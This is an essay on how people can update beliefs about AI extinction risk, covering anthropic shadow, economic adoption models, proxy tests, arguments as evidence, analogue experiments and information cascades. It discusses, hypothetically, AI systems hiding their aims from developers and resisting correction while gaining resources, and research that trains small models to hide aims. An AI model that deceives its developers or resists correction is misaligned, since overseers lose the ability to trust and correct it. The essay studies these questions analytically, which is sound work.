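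Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He begins with an example from Ćirković et al. in which a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. In any one period, the chance of an eruption that people survive is 5%, and the chance of no eruption is 50%. One in eleven of the periods that leave survivors therefore contains an eruption, so the survivors' records show a frequency 5.5 times lower than the true chance.

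Thomas accepts this arithmetic, but it works out the record survivors will probably have from a known chance of eruption, whereas survivors need to estimate the chance from their record. The more periods people have survived, the more strongly their survival suggests that eruptions are rare. Given that they have survived, the eruptions on record suggest a chance higher than the observed frequency, 5.5 times higher in this example. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good estimate. Thomas says that considering only one of them is a form of base-rate neglect, like interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

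The same thing is easier to see if the survivors count the eruptions first. They estimate the chance of an eruption from that count, as they would estimate a coin's bias from a count of heads. Whether any eruption was fatal depends on how deadly eruptions are, which they already know, so learning that none was fatal gives them no further evidence about how often eruptions come. A reply to the forum post *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes this point with a coin and a tile. Someone flips a coin hundreds of times, and each head may lead him to paint a blue tile red. If he has counted the heads, the colour of the tile gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias.

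The strongest intuition on the other side comes from the example of a fishing net. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so catching no small fish doesn't show whether the pond has any. Thomas answers that this depends on how the net came to have its holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are themselves evidence that there are no small fish. He compares human history to the designed net, because a long line of generations would have been improbable if fatal events were frequent. He also imagines a Martian watching the Earth who would have survived whatever happened here. She can clearly treat human survival as evidence, and Thomas argues that a human who knows everything she knows has no reason to conclude otherwise.

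One step in Thomas's argument is contestable. If a coin toss affects how many people will exist, a person who doesn't yet know which of the possible people she is cannot match her credence in heads to the coin's known chance both before and after she learns her identity. Thomas matches it afterwards, in ordinary situations, and accepts whatever credences this implies before she learns it. He acknowledges that this is controversial, but finds it odd that estimating a coin's bias should depend on how many people the coin might bring into existence. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argued against correcting for the effect, but warned that its conclusions were extremely uncertain.

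Thomas seems to be right about the ten trials, and if he is, a survivor may move to 8%. But she may move only as far as the trials justify, and for AI they justify little. Humans have been around for roughly 200,000 years, and Thomas recounts a calculation on which this supports a natural extinction rate of one in a hundred million per year a million times more strongly than a rate of seven in a hundred thousand. Those 200,000 yearly trials were against natural hazards, and none tested machines that can outperform people at the things that confer power.

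### Economic models of a dangerous technology

Economists have studied the ten-trials problem as a question about how fast to adopt a technology. The best-known model is due to Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. A new technology grows faster than the old one and every sector of the economy can use it, but it may lead to a disaster. If it will, the disaster comes at a random time, with a constant rate λ. Write μ for the belief that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened so far. Over time it changes at the rate

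−λ × μ × (1 − μ)

This is Bayes' rule applied to years without a disaster. Each such year lowers the odds that a disaster is coming by the same proportion, just as each safe trial above lowered them by 10%. In their worked example, the belief starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser misuses too. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so about 21 years without one lower the odds as much as ten safe trials. The planner should adopt the technology slowly at first and more quickly later, reaching full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and after almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster.

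They give two reasons why the better technology should spread more slowly. First, the damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so faster growth means a larger loss when the disaster comes, and half of the sectors in the example cannot switch back. Second, when growth is fast, the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices little of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the disaster's timing does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so their planner learns as much by waiting as by using it. They also assume that after a disaster the planner is still there to react and can return to an old technology. Both assumptions are fairly natural for the harms they mostly have in mind, such as disinformation and mass unemployment. Neither fits the trials in the table above, where the hazard comes from running the system and no one remains to react.

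Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gets a different answer. His model has two periods, and harm shows up only through use. If society adopts a harmful technology at 30% of full scale, it has a 30% chance of discovering the harm. Suppose full adoption has a benefit of 1 per period and a harm of 3, and the second period counts for 90% of the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if she thinks harm is less than 33% likely. If she can learn by adopting and can reverse the decision, she should adopt fully at any probability up to about 49%, because she can stop before the second period if the technology proves harmful. (The January 2024 manuscript's formula for this threshold has a minus sign where the expected value it comes from gives a plus.) If she cannot reverse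 adoption, an optimistic planner should slow down to learn, while a moderately pessimistic one should try on a small scale a technology she would otherwise have avoided.

The gain from learning by doing depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is the loss of everything that would have followed, say a thousand times the benefit of one period, the threshold for full adoption falls from 49% to 0.2%. Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that fears of catastrophe concern systems unlike those in use. His result therefore gives little support for learning about extinction by trial, and he does not claim otherwise.

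More recent models combine the two ways of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass, and that cannot scale back down. Later news can change the meaning of earlier signals, for example when a side effect becomes visible only after enough time has gone by. People might therefore find the ten safe trials reassuring one year and, after learning more, stop doing so the next. A regulator who does not know what the firm is learning gets the best worst-case outcome by capping how fast the firm may scale and adjusting the cap as information arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe the firm's problem as substantially more general than a bandit. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) derives a similar rule for research itself, a quota that the regulator extends if she thinks further learning is worth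 the risk and tightens if her worries grow.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) directly addresses the problem of weak and strong systems. It treats how far safety knowledge carries over to stronger models as one of the unknowns, and considers thirteen possible versions of the technology. It assigns them no probabilities and looks for the rule whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with what an informed planner would have achieved. This approach suits people who cannot agree on a starting credence, because it doesn't require one.

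None of these models includes a network. Adding one to Acemoglu and Lensman's would change nothing, because everyone can already see that no disaster has happened. A second planner who starts at 2% would be at 0.7% after 21 years, when the first is at 8%. Both have learned the same amount, and their odds still differ by the same factor as at the start.

### Research approaches as arms

The bandit model fits much better if the arms are approaches to research and a success is a result worth publishing. A group that tries a new way of checking whether an AI model is deceiving its users knows within months whether it has found something. It can try again, its colleagues can read about the result, and researchers mostly work on approaches they believe in, so most of the five assumptions hold at least roughly. A small field whose members all read the same discouraging paper might drop a good approach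 too early, which is some reason to keep research groups partly separate. As Rosenstock and colleagues found, though, this reason applies when approaches differ only slightly in their prospects and weakens when one is plainly better.

A field can also narrow for reasons other than its network. Gans notes that markets, and scientists' wish to beat established benchmarks, can concentrate AI development on a few architectures. He cites the history of nuclear power, in which military criteria steered the choice of reactors, and work on how rewards for the latest advance keep scientists on their existing path. He worries that by the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be too far advanced for anyone to switch to a safer one. He recommends funding architectures that the market neglects. This is close to Zollman's case for diversity, but it doesn't depend on anyone having been misled by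 bad luck.

But such a community learns only which approach produces publishable results. Suppose one approach succeeds 60% of the time, but its results have no bearing on whether AI will end humanity. Another succeeds 40% of the time, and each of its results would double or halve the odds. A community that solves its bandit problem perfectly settles on the first approach, and from then on its papers don't change its credence that AI will end humanity.

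If reviewers and funders prefer results that agree with what they already believe, the success rate of an approach depends on the community's opinions as well as on the world. A run of published papers reporting danger, or reporting safety, would then partly reflect the views of the people who accepted them. An outsider who treated the papers as independent trials would count the reviewers' prior opinion several times.

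### Proxy tests

The remaining option is to let the arm be an experiment on a testable claim that bears on the existential claim. For example, the claim "systems of this kind hide their aims from their developers" might have probability 0.9 if the existential claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Someone with a credence of 5% in the existential claim would then have a credence of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6, or 61.5%, in the testable one.

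Now give her unlimited testing, so that she becomes certain about the testable claim. If it is true, her credence in the existential claim becomes 0.045/0.615, or about 7.3%. If it is false, the figure is 0.005/0.385, or about 1.3%. No amount of testing of this claim can take her outside that range. When she is only partly convinced, with a credence t in the testable claim, her credence in the existential claim is

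t × 7.3% + (1 − t) × 1.3%

as long as the tests bear on the existential claim only through the testable one. This is a weighted average, which moves from one end of the range to the other as the results come in and then stops.

In a bandit model with visible results, agents who keep testing end up agreeing because their credences in the same claim all go to 0 or all go to 1. They can also agree in this way about a proxy and still disagree widely about the question they care about. The people in the table below all accept the same test results.

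| Credence in the existential claim at the start | Probability of the testable claim if the existential claim is true | Probability if it is false | Credence after the testable claim proves true | Credence after it proves false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.4% | 17% |

The person in the last row might think that visible deception in early systems would frighten governments into acting, and so make a catastrophe less likely. She would then find the result mildly reassuring, though it alarms everyone else. All four understand the experiment correctly but disagree about what it implies, and repeating it does not address that disagreement.

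Proxy tests can do more than this example suggests. If the existential claim can't be true unless the testable claim is, then disproving the testable claim also disproves the existential one. But confirming the testable claim can multiply credence in the existential claim by at most 1 divided by the prior credence in the testable claim. In the example, that is a factor of about 1.6, which would raise credence in the existential claim to at most 8.1%. Tests can therefore raise concern most when they confirm something that few people expected.

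Several proxies together can change a belief more than one can. If five testable claims each have the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 and are otherwise independent, finding all of them true would raise someone's belief in the risk from 5% to 29%. If the five are the same claim in different wording, her belief should rise only to 7.3%, as it would after one claim, because the other four add no evidence. Tests that use similar methods on similar systems are likely to produce a change between these two.

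The model also needs some basis for numbers like 0.9 and 0.6. Development economists face a milder version of this problem when they estimate a programme's long-run effect from early outcomes, because they can check their method against actual long-run results. Bernard, Lee and Wang, in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, did this with nine randomised trials. Nobody can assemble a similar set of cases that records both the result of a test for deception and the fate of humanity, so the link between them has to rest on argument.

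Network structure can still matter for the proxy. If only people who believe the testable claim test it, a densely connected community may abandon a true claim after an unlucky run of results, as Zollman's researchers did. Its members would then be stuck with a credence in the testable claim of 50% or less. The person who started at 5% would end up with a credence in the existential claim of between 1.3% and 4.3%, whereas she would have reached 7.3% in a luckier or more sparsely connected community.

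## How arguments and analogies can count as evidence

Someone who links a test for deception to the fate of humanity has to get her probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 mostly from arguments. Bandit models don't help her do this. Each trial in Zollman's model has a known likelihood ratio, but an argument does not, and on the standard account of Bayesian reasoning an argument should not change her beliefs at all.

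That account assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what she believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. An argument can still change her mind if it gives her new facts, but much of the case for AI risk uses familiar material. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual version in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running and gain resources, because both help it reach the goal. A system that can improve itself may quickly become more capable than people. When people notice that it isn't doing what they meant, it will resist correction, and it will be capable enough to succeed. Someone might partly accept each step for years without putting them together, whereas a logically omniscient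 person would have done so at once.

Real people's credences are often inconsistent, and an argument can reveal this. Suppose three premises entail a conclusion and someone gives each premise a credence of 0.9. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 0.3, so her credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.7. If it is 0.1, she has to change something. The rules of probability don't determine whether she should raise her credence in the conclusion or lower it in a premise, and two sensible people can make opposite choices.

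### Learning that one thing follows from another

The philosopher of science Clark Glymour described this difficulty in 1980 as the "problem of old evidence". For example, astronomers knew long before 1915 that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that existing theory could not explain. Einstein then showed that general relativity implies the shift, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But they were already certain of the shift, so it had probability 1 whether the theory was true or false, and the likelihood ratio was 1.

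Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, answered that physicists did learn something new in 1915: that general relativity entails the shift in Mercury's perihelion. He dropped the assumption of logical omniscience and treated the entailment as a statement that people can doubt and later come to know. His main requirement was that anyone certain of both the theory and the entailment must also be certain of the shift. He proved that a person can meet this requirement and still become more confident in the theory when she learns of the entailment. His proof shows that an argument can count as evidence, but it doesn't establish when it does.

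Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, gave conditions under which it does. They replaced entailment with the looser idea that a theory adequately explains a fact, and asked whether the theory's best competitor explains that fact too. The table shows one set of made-up credences that meets their conditions.

| What explains the known fact | Credence in the theory |
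|---|---|
| Only the theory | 0.6 |
| Both the theory and its competitor | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.3 |
| Only the competitor | 0.1 |

The conditions require her credence to be higher in the first row than in the last two, and her credence in the second row to be higher than in the last and at least as high as in the third. Learning that the theory explains the fact leaves only the first two rows. Her credence in each of these is at least as high as in either of the other two, so her overall credence goes up. If she thought all four rows equally likely, it rises from 0.35 to 0.5.

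Eva and Hartmann (2020), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, found that these conditions allow someone to have a higher credence in a theory when it and a competitor both explain a fact than when the theory alone does. She might then lose confidence in the theory on learning that the competitor fails to explain the fact. Eva and Hartmann prefer a simpler account, in which a theory gains support when people become more confident that it is the only available explanation of the fact. Astronomers had proposed an unseen planet and a ring of matter around the Sun to explain Mercury's orbit, but by 1915 these were not serious competitors to general relativity. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argued that no solution of Garber's type can work and that ordinary Bayesian theory can solve the problem of old evidence without one. Kinney, in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions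 to the problem of old evidence*, found Hartmann and Fitelson's version either unsound or under-motivated.

Eva and Hartmann's emphasis on competing explanations is useful for arguments about AI. Suppose someone learns that the case for catastrophe explains why AI systems sometimes follow the letter of an instruction but miss its point. People who expect such faults to be routine and fixable can explain them too, so this should persuade her much less than Einstein's explanation persuaded the physicists.

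Garber's reasoner also learns a fact of logic, whereas most people who hear an argument about AI learn only that a chain of reasoning looks good to them. Clever people can produce good-looking reasoning for false conclusions as well. If they could do so for 90% of true conclusions of this kind and 60% of false ones, hearing a good-looking argument would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. (That also assumes she would have heard an equally good argument on the other side, which depends on her network.)

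### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

An argument often comes with a number, such as a 50% chance of catastrophe, and she has to decide how much of it to accept. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that such a number is really the probability of the event if the argument is sound. To get the probability of the event itself, she has to average over both possibilities:

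P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if unsound) × P(unsound)

Their main example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million, and the case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

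This result depends almost entirely on how likely she thinks the catastrophe is if the report is wrong. If she put that chance at one in a million, the total would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this probability is generally the hardest to estimate, but they argue that the report's own figure hardly matters once the chance of a flaw is much larger than that figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, some people feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance that some assumption behind such a figure is mistaken must be vastly larger than the figure.

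Ord and colleagues note that the same formula also lowers high estimates. Suppose an argument for a 50% chance of catastrophe has a 30% chance of being sound, and she would otherwise put the risk at 2%. Her overall estimate is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 2%, or about 16%. That result depends mostly on her confidence in the argument and little on the 2% fallback figure.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Total if the risk is otherwise 0.1% | Total if otherwise 2% | Total if otherwise 10% |
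|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| 30% | 15% | 16% | 22% |
| 60% | 30% | 31% | 34% |

Two people can agree on what an argument would prove if it were sound and still disagree widely about the risk, because one gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound and the other gives it 60%.

Records of past errors give some idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found an observed retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000. The study used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower bound on the share that are flawed. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though many were rounding or transcription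 errors.

These are failure rates for arguments that other specialists can check against data or redo. For an argument about future AI, it is more useful to divide the possible errors as Ord and colleagues do. They ask whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly to the case, and whether the calculation is correct, and they multiply the three probabilities. Someone might assign 0.7 to the theory that capable systems with goals will seek resources, 0.5 to the claim that the systems developers build will be like that, and 0.9 to the reasoning from there to catastrophe, for a product of about 0.3. That person may learn more from seeing that most of their doubt concerns the second claim than from the total.

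A second argument should raise her estimate of the risk only if it could be sound when the first is not. Suppose she hears two arguments, each with a 30% chance of being sound and each implying a 50% risk. If their soundness is independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 51%, and her estimate rises from 16% to about 26%. If both rest on the same premise about what developers will build, they may be either both sound or both unsound. Her estimate should then stay near 16%, and treating the arguments as independent would count the same evidence twice.

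*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of numbers this rough, on the grounds that people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with imprecise expert judgements when there is nothing better. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger before its last launch without large statistical trials to draw on. The paper also denies that worry about AI is a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands a sacrifice by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Its reason is that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. The unsound-argument rule weakens this reply a little, because she should discount a claimed 50% before she uses it. But an argument for 50% would contribute less than one in a million only if its chance of being sound were below one in 500,000.

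### What a failed search for alternatives shows

The 30% might go up if many people had looked for a flaw in the argument and found none. Similar reasoning is common in physics. The characteristic effects of string theory lie many orders of magnitude beyond the reach of present experiments, but some physicists trust it partly because nobody has found another theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that failing to find an alternative can raise the credence that an untested theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations.

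Their reasoner doesn't know how many alternatives there are. An alternative is a distinct theory that meets the same theoretical constraints, fits the existing data and makes distinguishable predictions. The theorem has five conditions:

- If she knew the number of alternatives, learning that nobody had found one would not change her credence in the theory.
- The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem. Difficulty here includes the scientists' skill and resources.
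- More alternatives never make a failed search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
- More alternatives never make it more probable that scientists have already hit on an adequate theory.
- She takes at least two numbers of alternatives seriously, and the smaller one makes both a failed search and an adequate theory more probable.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that there are no alternatives and that there are many. The theory has a 90% chance of being adequate in the first case and 20% in the second, so her credence in it is 55%. She also thinks the problem is as likely to be easy as hard. If there are many alternatives, a search for them fails 10% of the time on an easy problem and 80% on a hard one. If there are none, it always fails. After a failed search, her credence that there are no alternatives rises from 50% to 69%, and her credence in the theory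 rises from 55% to 68%.

Her credence that the problem is hard also rises, from 50% to 62%. Dawid and colleagues treat this as the main weakness of the argument, because the search may have failed mainly because the problem was too hard for the searchers. Had she been 90% sure from the start that the problem was hard, the same failure would have raised her credence in the theory only to 60%. Dawid and colleagues suggest checking how often similar theories in the same research programme have passed later tests. If they often have, there were probably few alternatives to them, and she may expect the new theory to have few alternatives too. Particle physicists had this kind of support for the Higgs mechanism, which they trusted long before the Large Hadron Collider could look for the particle.

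Philosophers have disputed both the proof and its use. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singled out the assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of difficulty, and proved a more general theorem. Van Basshuysen (2015), writing as an empiricist, objected that the proof cannot convince anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without observation. Tushar Menon argued that the support is significant only if the reasoner implausibly tunes her starting credences. Dawid replied, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the necessary credences are plausible in a successful research field. That reply is not much use to people who study AI extinction risk, since nobody can point to earlier extinction forecasts that came true. Dawid and colleagues concede the same about philosophical theories,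 which have no record of tests to show how strongly a failed search for alternatives supports a theory.

The argument fails for the theory that advanced AI will end humanity, whether or not the conditions hold, because alternatives are easy to find. People may keep control of advanced systems, or may notice the danger and stop building them. Both alternatives fit everything observed so far but predict a different future.

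The theorem works better if flaws in the argument replace alternatives to the theory. Her evidence that the argument has no flaws is that nobody has found one, so she must ask how hard people have looked. Swoboda and colleagues found that scepticism about AI existential risk is common in interviews, opinion pieces and blogs but has received little rigorous academic treatment. One of the three popular objections they examine is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and biased systems. Even if true, this doesn't show a flaw in the argument for the risk.

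In the earlier example, the argument for a 50% risk has a 30% chance of being sound, and the risk is 2% otherwise. If the search for flaws has been so thin that it would miss one 90% of the time, finding none raises the chance that the argument is sound only to 32%, and her credence in the catastrophe from 16% to 17%. If the search was thorough enough to miss a flaw only 30% of the time, the figures would be 59% and 30%. A thorough search by sceptics could therefore change her credence a lot, even if it found no flaw.

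Another obstacle is that people disagree about whether the search for flaws has failed. Critics think they have found some, and defenders think they have answered them. In physics, by contrast, everyone can usually see whether someone has proposed a rival theory.

Failure to find a way to make advanced AI pursue the intended ends is a different kind of evidence from the lack of rivals to string theory. String theory may lack rivals only because they are hard to find. In AI safety, a failed search supports concern whether there is no solution or only a very hard one, since a solution that people cannot find in time will not protect them. The strength of this evidence again depends on the effort so far. If researchers would have failed up to now 80% of the time even on a solvable problem, their failure has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. If a solution has to wait for systems that nobody has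 built yet, the ratio is 1.

### Analogies and laboratory stand-ins

Analogies raise the same difficulty as arguments. People often compare advanced AI to the human species, whose intelligence gave it power over other animals. Everyone already knew this about humans, so on the standard account the comparison is old evidence. The philosopher Paul Bartha concludes that an analogy can at most make a claim plausible enough to deserve a non-negligible starting credence. Mary Hesse thought some analogies could do more, if the things being compared share a relevant property.

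An experiment on a stand-in does produce new evidence. The best-studied case concerns black holes, which physicists expect to give off faint heat, known as Hawking radiation. Thébault, in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), explains that detecting it is close to impossible because, for a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the radiation is about a hundred million times colder than the background radiation that fills space. In 1981 William Unruh proposed using a fluid that flows faster than sound as a substitute. Sound waves cannot escape upstream in such a fluid, much as light cannot escape from a black hole, and the equations for the two cases have the same form. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the equivalent of Hawking radiation in an ultracold gas.

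Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, asked whether such a result should raise anyone's credence about real black holes. They found that equations of the same form are not enough, because without a further connection the two systems could be independent. The connection has to be an assumption that both models share. Here it is that physics at extremely high frequencies, where the known theories probably break down, makes no significant difference to the radiation. The laboratory result then supports the black-hole model under four conditions:

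- The reasoner is neither certain of the shared assumption nor certain that it is false.
- The black-hole model is more probable if the assumption is true.
- The laboratory model is more probable if the assumption is true.
- The observed result is more probable if the laboratory model is right.

Suppose she gives the shared assumption a probability of 60%, and the black-hole model 90% if the assumption is true and 10% if it is false. Her credence in the model starts at 58%. If each successful experiment on a new type of system has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 for the assumption, her credence in the model rises to 69% after one success and 86% after four. As with proxy tests, her credence has a ceiling, which here is 90%. Dardashti and colleagues also proved that, other things being equal, she learns more from a laboratory system she is less sure about, provided she gives the assumption a probability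 above 50%.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the reasoning begs the question. Laboratory work can show that anything the theory describes correctly would radiate. But physicists want to know whether the theory describes real black holes, and experiments on fluids cannot show that. They think the Bayesian version has the same fault in a milder form, because it assumes that the black-hole model depends on the shared assumption. They compare this to someone who doubts that a population, taken as a single system, could be conscious, but gives a 1% chance to the theory that anything with the right functional design is conscious. Observing thousands of conscious individuals would keep raising her credence, although she could fairly object that they have no bearing on her question.

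They are right that an experiment cannot establish the link it relies on, but there may be other reasons to believe in that link. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold had calculated that, under certain conditions, high-frequency physics makes little difference in either system. Crowther and colleagues answer that one of those conditions breaks a symmetry of relativity, and that other experiments suggest the symmetry holds. So the dispute is about how good the reasons for the link are, which is easier to settle than whether stand-ins can ever count as evidence.

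AI researchers also build stand-ins by training a small model to show a feared behaviour, such as hiding its aims, to study that behaviour before a more dangerous system has it. The shared assumption would be that the differences between small and advanced systems don't significantly affect whether training produces and preserves such behaviour. Suppose she gives this assumption a 50% chance of being true. She puts the chance that advanced systems will hide their aims at 60% if it is true and 20% if it is false, which makes 40% overall.

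If the researchers trained the model until it hid its aims, it was nearly certain to hide them whether or not the assumption is true. The likelihood ratio is about 1, and her credence that advanced systems will hide their aims stays at 40%. The experiment does show that such a model can hide its aims, which matters if she doubted that. She can learn more from results the researchers didn't build in, such as whether the behaviour survives training meant to remove it. If survival has probability 0.8 when the assumption is true and 0.4 when it is false, observing it raises her credence in the assumption to 67% and her credence that advanced systems will hide their aims to 47%. More results of this kind cannot raise the second figure above 60%.

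As with proxy tests, repeating the experiment on similar models would add little evidence compared with repeating it on models that differ in design, size and training.

AI researchers have one advantage over the physicists. They can predict from small models how a medium-sized one will behave and then check, whereas physicists cannot build a fluid tank that is halfway to being a black hole. These checks test the shared assumption itself, but only up to the largest system that people can safely study. A system capable of overpowering people is as inaccessible to a cautious experimenter as a black hole, so Crowther and colleagues' objection applies in full to such systems.

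## Models in which people pool opinions and no new evidence arrives

People who cannot safely experiment on a system capable of overpowering them can still ask what others think. In some models, each agent starts with an opinion or some private evidence, and from then on agents only hear from each other. Nobody sees an outcome, so these models fit the existential claim more directly than bandit models do. They still have conditions, which concern whether people report honestly, what credences they started from, and whether listeners know where an opinion came from.

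### Verdicts given one after another

In Zollman's marble example, a run of announcements hid the evidence of everyone who came later. The chance that such a run is wrong can be calculated exactly in the simplest version of the model, which comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). People decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has one private clue and sees earlier people's choices but not their clues. Adopters get a payoff that nobody after them sees.

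Suppose each clue is right two times in three, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. The first person follows her clue, so the second person can infer what it was. If his clue agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the odds are even, and we assume he follows his own clue. The first two choices therefore reveal both clues. If they match, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of that choice, and a contrary clue would only lower them to 2 to 1 for the third person. She therefore copies the others whatever her clue is. Her choice reveals nothing about her clue, so the fourth person is in the same position and also copies, and an information cascade has begun. If the first two choices differ, the clues cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

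The outcome depends on the first pair to match. A pair matches on the right answer with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and on the wrong answer with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. If the two don't match, the outcome depends on the next pair. The first matching pair is right four times as often as wrong, so the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) gives the same figure for a version with marbles in an urn. After ten people, there is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun. If a hundred people had shown each other their clues instead, the majority of clues would have favored the wrong answer less than one time in a thousand.

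In the 1992 paper, people toss a coin when their odds are even. This makes two matching choices weaker evidence, because the second person may have had the opposite clue and matched the first person's choice by chance.

| Chance that a clue is right | Wrong cascade if people with even odds follow their own clue | Wrong cascade if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 37% |
| 67% | 20% | 29% |
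| 80% | 6% | 14% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |

A little overconfidence can therefore help the group. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) consider a second person who slightly overrates her own clue. She never tosses the coin, so everyone from the third person on decides better on average.

A better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If the first person's clue is right 70% of the time and everyone else's 67%, the second person should follow her whatever his own clue is, and so should everyone after him. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 80% if the first speaker were ordinary and there were no coin-tossing. The 2021 survey mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem. In public discussion of AI risk, the best-known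 people often speak first.

A cascade of a thousand people may rest on two clues, so it breaks easily. If someone publishes one more clue of ordinary strength that points the other way, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next person whose own clue also points that way returns to even odds. The size of a majority is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. A wrong consensus of this kind is easy to correct once a new clue appears, but for the existential claim that clue would have to be a proxy test or a new argument.

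### When a cascade cannot be wrong for ever

*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows that the group is certain to settle on the right answer only if there is no limit to how strong a private clue can be, in either direction. If every clue is right two times in three, no clue has a likelihood ratio above 2, so none can overturn public odds of 4. If there is no limit, there is always some chance that the next person has evidence strong enough to overturn the public odds, however large, so someone will eventually break a wrong consensus.

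Private evidence about the existential claim probably doesn't meet this condition. In the earlier example of a testable claim about hidden aims, no test result could multiply anyone's odds by more than 1.5 or divide them by more than 4. Someone may have thought of an argument that nobody else knows, but if there is also a limit to how far an argument can shift someone's odds, wrong cascades remain possible.

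Nor can anyone check whether extremely strong clues exist. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, no data could distinguish a world in which such clues are very rare from one in which there are none. Even if they exist, the group's average wait to reach the right answer may be infinite. And if acquiring clues takes even a little effort, people eventually stop, however strong the clues might have been. Someone who would need weeks to study the case for AI risk may reasonably decide not to bother if she sees that everyone she respects has reached the same verdict.

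Smith and Sørensen found that learning can also stop when people differ in what they want as well as in what they know. Beliefs can settle at a point where no one can learn anything from past choices, even though people still act on their own information. Suppose some people call for a halt to AI development because they expect a catastrophe, and others because they dislike its effect on jobs. A listener who can't tell the two groups apart may learn little about the risk from the number of people calling for a halt.

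### Why finer reports help

Cascades arise because a verdict does not show how strong the evidence behind it was. If people gave their exact credences, listeners could recover the strength of each person's evidence, provided that people report honestly and start from the same prior, and that listeners know who had heard whom. Suppose the first person says 67% and the second, having heard the first, says 80%. Their odds are about 2 and 4, so a listener can divide 4 by 2 and conclude that the second person's own clue had a likelihood ratio of 2. If the second person had said 50%, the ratio would have been one half.

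Allowing people a few more answers does not always lead them to reveal what they know. In one of the survey's examples, people name a number between 0 and 1, the truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the squared distance between the two. Each clue is right 70% of the time. If the only permitted answers are 0 and 1, the first person's answer reveals her clue. If one half is also permitted, she does best to choose it whatever her clue was, because her expected penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.30. Everyone after her does the same. With five evenly spaced answers the group does much better, but if clues are right only 51% of the time, even 49 answers are no better than three. Similarly, a community in which the safest thing to say about AI risk is "it's very uncertain" could hide what its members know.

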